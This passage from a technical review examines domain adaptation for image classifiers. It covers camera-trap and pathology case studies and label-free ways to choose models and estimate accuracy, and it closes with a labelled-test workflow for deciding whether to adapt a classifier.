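Fine-tuning suffered from class imbalance as well as changes over time. When Jeon and colleagues trained on labels from all periods at once, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species at a camera made up about 71% of its pictures on average, and the model learned to favour them even though its backbone could already recognise the rare species. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule predicts this kind of failure from biased training data.

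A different loss and a smaller update repaired much of the damage. If $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of species $c$ and $\eta_c$ the model's score for it, the balanced loss is

$$-\log\frac{n_y e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{\eta_c}}.$$

With 4,500 deer and 45 foxes, the factors $n_c$ in the formula already favor deer 100 to 1, so the network's scores don't have to include that preference. The factors are removed at test time. Jeon and colleagues combined this loss with LoRA, which freezes the backbone and trains small added matrices. In a test with labels from all periods, the loss or LoRA alone added less than 1%, but combining them helped substantially.

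At the 20 cameras, the combination reached 82.2% accuracy, and training on labels from all periods raised this to 90.4%. Compared with the untouched model, accuracy fell at five of the 20 cameras, four of which had started above 84%, although Jeon and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Accuracy rose most at the cameras where BioCLIP 2 had been least accurate.

A move between continents can be harder still. In *WildIng*, CLIP with a small trained adapter scored 84.8% on African camera-trap images like those it had learned from, but 16.2% on American ones. The two collections need not contain the same species, so the drop may reflect new classes as well as a new place. *WildIng* proposes adding language rather than unlabelled target images. A vision-language model describes the animal in words, and the classifier compares both the picture and the description with descriptions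 of each species. This improved BioCLIP's accuracy under the geographical shift by 30%.

### Specialist backbones at new hospitals

To measure how strongly the features of pathology backbones cluster by hospital, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these backbones on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image $i$ they found the 50 images with the most similar features and computed

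$$R=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}},$$

adding up both counts over all images. If 30 of an image's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, that image alone would give 0.75.

Only one backbone, Virchow2, had a robustness score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score mentioned, 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the older Phikon. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

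Shen and colleagues showed that features can transfer well without alignment, so information about the centre isn't harmful in itself. De Jong and colleagues therefore also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

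A linear classifier might ignore some of this information, so the nearest-neighbour result may overstate the danger. But the test images came from the same five centres as the labelled ones, and images from a new hospital could be harder to classify. De Jong and colleagues did not test adaptation. SwAV's gain on the WILDS slides suggests that unlabelled slides from the new hospital can help, but that model did not start from a modern pathology backbone.

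## How should someone running a classifier decide whether to adapt it?

The safest way to decide is to label a few hundred target images and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with and without adaptation. Without target labels, an operator can't measure how much accuracy the classifier has lost in the new setting or whether adaptation has restored it. Several methods choose or score models using only unlabelled images, but their errors often reach several percentage points, and adapting a strong backbone may improve accuracy by no more than that.

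### How published methods choose their settings

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the weight of the alignment loss and the number of training steps. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined 49 conference papers to see how researchers choose these settings. Of the 35 with official code, 30 chose settings by accuracy on the full set of target labels, and three more used target labels in part. Six papers described a label-free criterion, but the code for five of them used the target labels.

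Published accuracies therefore mostly show what a method can reach when the target labels are known. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers of the VisDA contest faced the same problem. They had to keep the target labels secret, and the source labels were a poor guide for choosing a model. So they released a separate labelled set that matched neither source nor target, which an operator rarely has.

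### Choosing settings without target labels

The operator scores each candidate model with a label-free criterion and keeps the one with the best score. The candidates are usually checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals during training.

| Criterion | What earns a good score | Known or likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct labels on held-out source images | Often ranks the unadapted model first |
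| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | Low loss on the source images that look most like the target | Scores can become extremely large |
| Entropy | Confident predictions on target images | A model that confidently gives every image the same label scores well |
| Information maximisation | Confident predictions spread over many classes | Favours equal class frequencies |
| Soft neighbourhood density | Target images with many close neighbours in the features | Features that form a single cluster score well |
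| ClassAMI | Predicted classes that match the clusters in the features | Clusters may follow something other than class |

Information maximisation shows how a criterion can guard against one failure and invite another. With $p_i$ the predicted probabilities for target image $i$ and $H$ the entropy, the score is

$$H\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i).$$

A model that is certain every picture shows a chair scores 0, because both terms are 0. But a correct model also scores low if 90% of the pictures show chairs.

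Such failures happen in practice. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented soft neighbourhood density as simpler and more effective than competing criteria. Musgrave and colleagues used it and DEV to choose among many methods and settings. For each of the six Office-31 shifts, each criterion selected a model with 3.2% accuracy, or one in 31, which is what a model gets by giving every image the same label. Discarding models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's raised the accuracy of DEV's selections to between 45% and 92%, but did not help soft neighbourhood density.

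Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, scoring a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods, mostly with ResNet-50. The table shows their results averaged over 12 shifts in each test set. It pairs MCC with ClassAMI and the other two methods with source accuracy, because these criteria worked best for each method overall.

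| | Office-Home, chosen with target labels | Office-Home, chosen without | DomainNet (126 classes), chosen with target labels | DomainNet (126 classes), chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 71.4 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| CDAN | 67.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| DANN | 68.1 | 63.5 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Source-only, for comparison | 63.0 | 63.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

MCC kept most of its gain when models were selected without target labels. CDAN and DANN lost their whole seven-point gain on DomainNet, because their models were selected by source accuracy, which was highest before adaptation started. These results also benefit from hindsight, since Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to find the best selection criterion for each method. Someone with a new target has to guess which criterion suits their method.

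### Stronger backbones and medical images

Newer criteria and backbones have not solved the problem. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 criteria and ten adaptation methods on eleven shifts between collections of brain scans, chest X-rays or eye images. No criterion was reliable throughout. On average, the best criterion for each shift chose a model 6.4 points less accurate than the best one available. For one shift between X-ray collections, they repeated the experiment with other backbones:

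| Backbone | Best available model | Best label-free choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 10.6 |
| ResMLP | 79.2 | 70.9 | 8.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 90.2 | 82.6 | 7.6 |
| DeiT | 86.5 | 80.4 | 6.1 |

The gap was smaller with the newer backbones, but still larger than many of the gains they get from adaptation. Part of the average gap is luck, because the brain-scan test sets contain only about 100 people and the best available model is chosen from more than a thousand checkpoints by its score on those same people. Luck matters less for the X-rays in the table, which come from a collection of almost 6,000.

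The criterion used to choose a checkpoint can decide whether adaptation appears to help. For one shift between two collections of Alzheimer's scans, Xiong and colleagues report results for eight criteria, each applied to both source-only and adapted checkpoints. The adapted model chosen was better than the source-only one under five criteria, though by only 0.1 points in one case, and worse under three. Selecting with DEV-N, a modified DEV, gave 80.9% without adaptation and 85.7% with it, while a criterion based on MCC's loss gave 84.2% without and 80.4% with. These networks had no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence about strong backbones.

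Combining criteria works better than relying on one. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), the same team used each criterion to pick a checkpoint from every adaptation method. They averaged the predictions of these checkpoints, then chose the one that agreed most with the average. Over seven shifts, this approach averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single criterion and 90.8% for choosing with target labels. It takes more computing time, because it requires training several methods with several settings, and training one method with one setting took 2 to 15 hours.

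### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who has ranked the models still needs to know whether the best one is accurate enough to use. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, the mean of its highest class probability on each target image. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects this estimate using labeled source images. If the classifier gets 10% of held-out source images wrong, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of all the held-out images fall below, say 0.7. If 35% of the target images fall below 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. Another estimate is how often two separately trained classifiers agree on the target images.

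*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these with its own method, which also uses CLIP. The method rescales CLIP's zero-shot probabilities to match the classifier's on the target images, then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It measures how well the classifier's prediction matches this average and applies a threshold set on source images, as in ATC. The classifiers were mostly ResNets and DenseNets. The table shows the average error of the estimate in percentage points.

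| | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Living-17, natural shifts | 22.1 | 11.1 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of 18 test sets | 12.3 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 6.5 |

The CLIP method helped most where the classifier's own confidence was most misleading. It did worse than average confidence on handwritten digits, where it was off by 12 points and average confidence by 2. Even the best average error, 6.5 points, is too large to detect a three-point gain from adaptation.

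### Agreement between classifiers built on CLIP

Agreement is more useful when we measure how it changes from source to target. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that for many shifts, a straight line relates neural networks' source accuracy to their target accuracy, and agreement between the networks follows almost the same line. Unlike target accuracy, agreement can be measured without labels.

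*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies this to linear probes on frozen CLIP features:

1. Train several probes from different random starting weights and for different lengths of time.
2. For each pair of probes, measure how often they give the same label on source images and on target images.
3. Fit a line to these pairs. If $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the source and target rates and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the line is $\Phi^{-1}(A_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)+b$.
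4. Insert a probe's source accuracy for $A_S$ and solve for $A_T$.

With invented values $a=1$ and $b=-0.8$, for example, a source accuracy of 90% gives an estimated target accuracy of 68%.

On the four Office-Home styles, the better of two versions of this method had an average error of 10% to 14% of the true accuracy, compared with 28% to 84% for ATC. At a true accuracy of 70%, an error of 12% is still about 8 percentage points. ATC did better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 3% compared with 8%, so neither method is always better.

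The method depends on the random starting weights. On artificially corrupted images, its error was 15% with them but 37% when the probes differed only in the order of their training images, because such probes agree too often on the target. The method also failed to predict the accuracy of different pretrained models used zero-shot, so it can't show whether zero-shot classification beats a trained probe. On the tumour slides and camera traps of WILDS, agreement did not follow a line closely enough for the estimate to be usable, but an operator can see this without labels and disregard the estimate.

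### PAS, a forecast made before adaptation

Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, try to predict accuracy before any adaptation takes place. The potential adaptability score (PAS) needs only a frozen backbone, labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It averages the source features of each class to get one centre per class, and then measures the cosine distance from each target image to its nearest centre, $d_1$, and its second nearest, $d_2$. The score is

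$$\text{PAS}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}.$$

A clip-art chair at distance 0.3 from the chairs and 0.4 from the tables contributes 0.25, and one equally far from both contributes 0.

Diniz and colleagues compared the score with the average published accuracy of many adaptation methods. Across all test sets and backbones, the rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that correlation comes from mixing easy and hard test sets. It was 0.81 within Office-Home and 0.56 within DomainNet.

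PAS seems more useful for choosing a source than a backbone. With ResNet-50, it correctly ranked photographs above art and product pictures as the source for clip art. But it ranked ViT-B above Swin-B on all 12 Office-Home shifts, even though average accuracy after adaptation was 2 to 5.5 points higher with Swin-B. It also ranked DeiT-S above the larger DeiT-B on all 12, though DeiT-B was again more accurate every time. The averages for different backbones may include different adaptation methods, but such consistent reversals are a reason not to choose a backbone by PAS alone.

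PAS fails on pictures with several objects, because an image can lie close to the centre of a class that it contains but isn't labelled with. Diniz and colleagues tested backbones from ResNet to Swin, but their tables don't include CLIP or DINO. PAS also predicts accuracy after adaptation, not the gain from it. A high score may mean that source-only training would already do well, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to adapt.

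### Can an operator trust the classifier's confidence?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts images into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ images, accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_b$. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

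Ordinary classifiers tend to become overconfident under shift, while CLIP can be badly underconfident if its temperature is wrong. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "chair" and 0.25 with "table". CLIP predicts "chair" whether the temperature is 1 or 0.01, but the probability it gives is 51% at 1 and 99% at 0.01.

Li and colleagues chose the temperature by matching CLIP's predictions to those of the source-trained classifier on the unlabelled images. Compared with untempered similarities, this reduced CLIP's calibration error from 0.38 to 0.06 on a small version of ImageNet, but only from 0.47 to 0.32 on Entity-30, and it increased the error on digits. Untempered similarities are a weak baseline, because CLIP normally uses a temperature of about 0.01, which in several cases gave even lower errors than the matched temperature.

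Without target labels, no method can guarantee calibration on an arbitrary target. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Suitability Filter* that such a guarantee requires some assumption about how source and target differ. For example, if the target consists of groups that already occur in the source, an engineer can calibrate the classifier for each group in advance. The engineer can't do this for a hospital that uses a kind of scanner missing from the source data.

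Li and colleagues measured calibration without adaptation. It may be worse after adaptation, because minimum class confusion and self-training both push the classifier towards confident predictions on target images. Suppose the classifier labels 100 pictures with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. If training raises its confidence to 95% without changing any label, its accuracy is still 60%. A rise in confidence is therefore no evidence that adaptation worked. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) lists a criterion that has the same problem, because it scores a model by the adaptation method's own objective on held-out target images.

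### What 200 labelled images can show

Labels avoid these problems, and a few hundred are enough to detect a large gain. Suppose an operator labels 200 random target images and runs the classifier on them before and after adaptation. Images that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to compare them. Only the $c$ images that adaptation corrects and the $s$ images that it spoils matter, and a paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses

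$$z=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt{c+s}}.$$

If adaptation made no real difference, $z$ would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

| Corrected | Spoiled | Gain | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6 points | 2.3 |
| 16 | 12 | 2 points | 0.8 |

The six-point gain is probably real, although its 95% range runs from about 1 to 11 points. Testing both versions on the same images strengthens the evidence. If the operator had used a different set of 200 images for each version, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would give a $z$ of only about 1.6.

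The two-point gain could easily be chance. If adaptation keeps correcting and spoiling images at the same rates, $z$ grows with the square root of the number of images and reaches 1.96 at about 1,350. A test on that many images would still miss the gain half the time, because results vary around their expected value. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 2,750 images. For many operators, a gain that takes so many labeled images to confirm won't justify the extra training and upkeep.

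These calculations assume that the images are independent, but ten pictures of the same deer taken seconds apart provide little more information than one. The calculations also assume a single comparison. If an operator tries 20 settings on the same 200 images, the best setting will probably look better than it is, so the final test needs images that weren't used to choose it.

Musgrave and colleagues object that any available target labels should be used for training, and Englert and colleagues' finding that 186 labelled street scenes helped supports this. But using the labels for testing can prevent a harmful change that nobody would otherwise notice. After deciding whether to adapt the classifier, the person running it can train on those labels, provided that new ones replace them for testing.

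### An order of steps

1. **Label a random test set.** Two hundred images are a reasonable start. They should come from the pictures that the classifier will actually receive, spread over sites and dates. Images chosen because they look difficult would give a false picture of overall accuracy.

2. **Compare the baselines that need no target images.** These are zero-shot classification, a linear probe on frozen features and source-only fine-tuning, preferably starting from the trained probe. The operator should run all three on the same strong backbone where possible. Each takes less work than adaptation, and any of them may already be accurate enough. Adaptation then has to beat the best of the three.

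3. **Break the errors down by class and site.** An average can hide a camera or hospital where the classifier fails. With 20 images from a site and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured figure can easily be off by 18 points, so only large failures will show, and a suspicious site needs more labels. This step also reveals whether class frequencies have changed and whether the errors come from a misleading background or a different labelling rule, which alignment is unlikely to repair.

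4. **Try adaptation if substantial errors remain and the shift looks suitable.** A cheap first attempt is to move the class centres on frozen features, as in the clustering method SCA. After that, one or two established methods are enough. Maracani and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of some source-free methods, despite careful work, so a high score in a single paper is a poor reason to choose one.

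The unadapted model should stay among the candidates. A consensus of several criteria can narrow the candidates, but the final choice is better made with a separate set of labels. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, choosing with 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the images for the other shifts, gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best criterion. With five scans or 1% of the images, the average was only 74.8%, so very few labels can be worse than none when there are many candidates. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which images to label. If the images are chosen this way, the paired test should still use the random images from step 1.

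5. **Keep monitoring after deployment.** Pouget and colleagues' suitability filter uses labelled source images to learn how signals such as confidence relate to correct predictions. It then estimates accuracy on new unlabelled images and tests whether it has fallen by more than a margin set in advance. The answer is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so the burden of proof is on the classifier. On satellite images, the filter detected every drop of more than 3 points, but it depends on calibration, and an engineer has to refit it whenever adaptation changes the model. A small random sample of fresh labels provides an independent check. With 50 images a month and 85% accuracy, the monthly figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single bad month means little, but several in a row are a reason to return to step 2.
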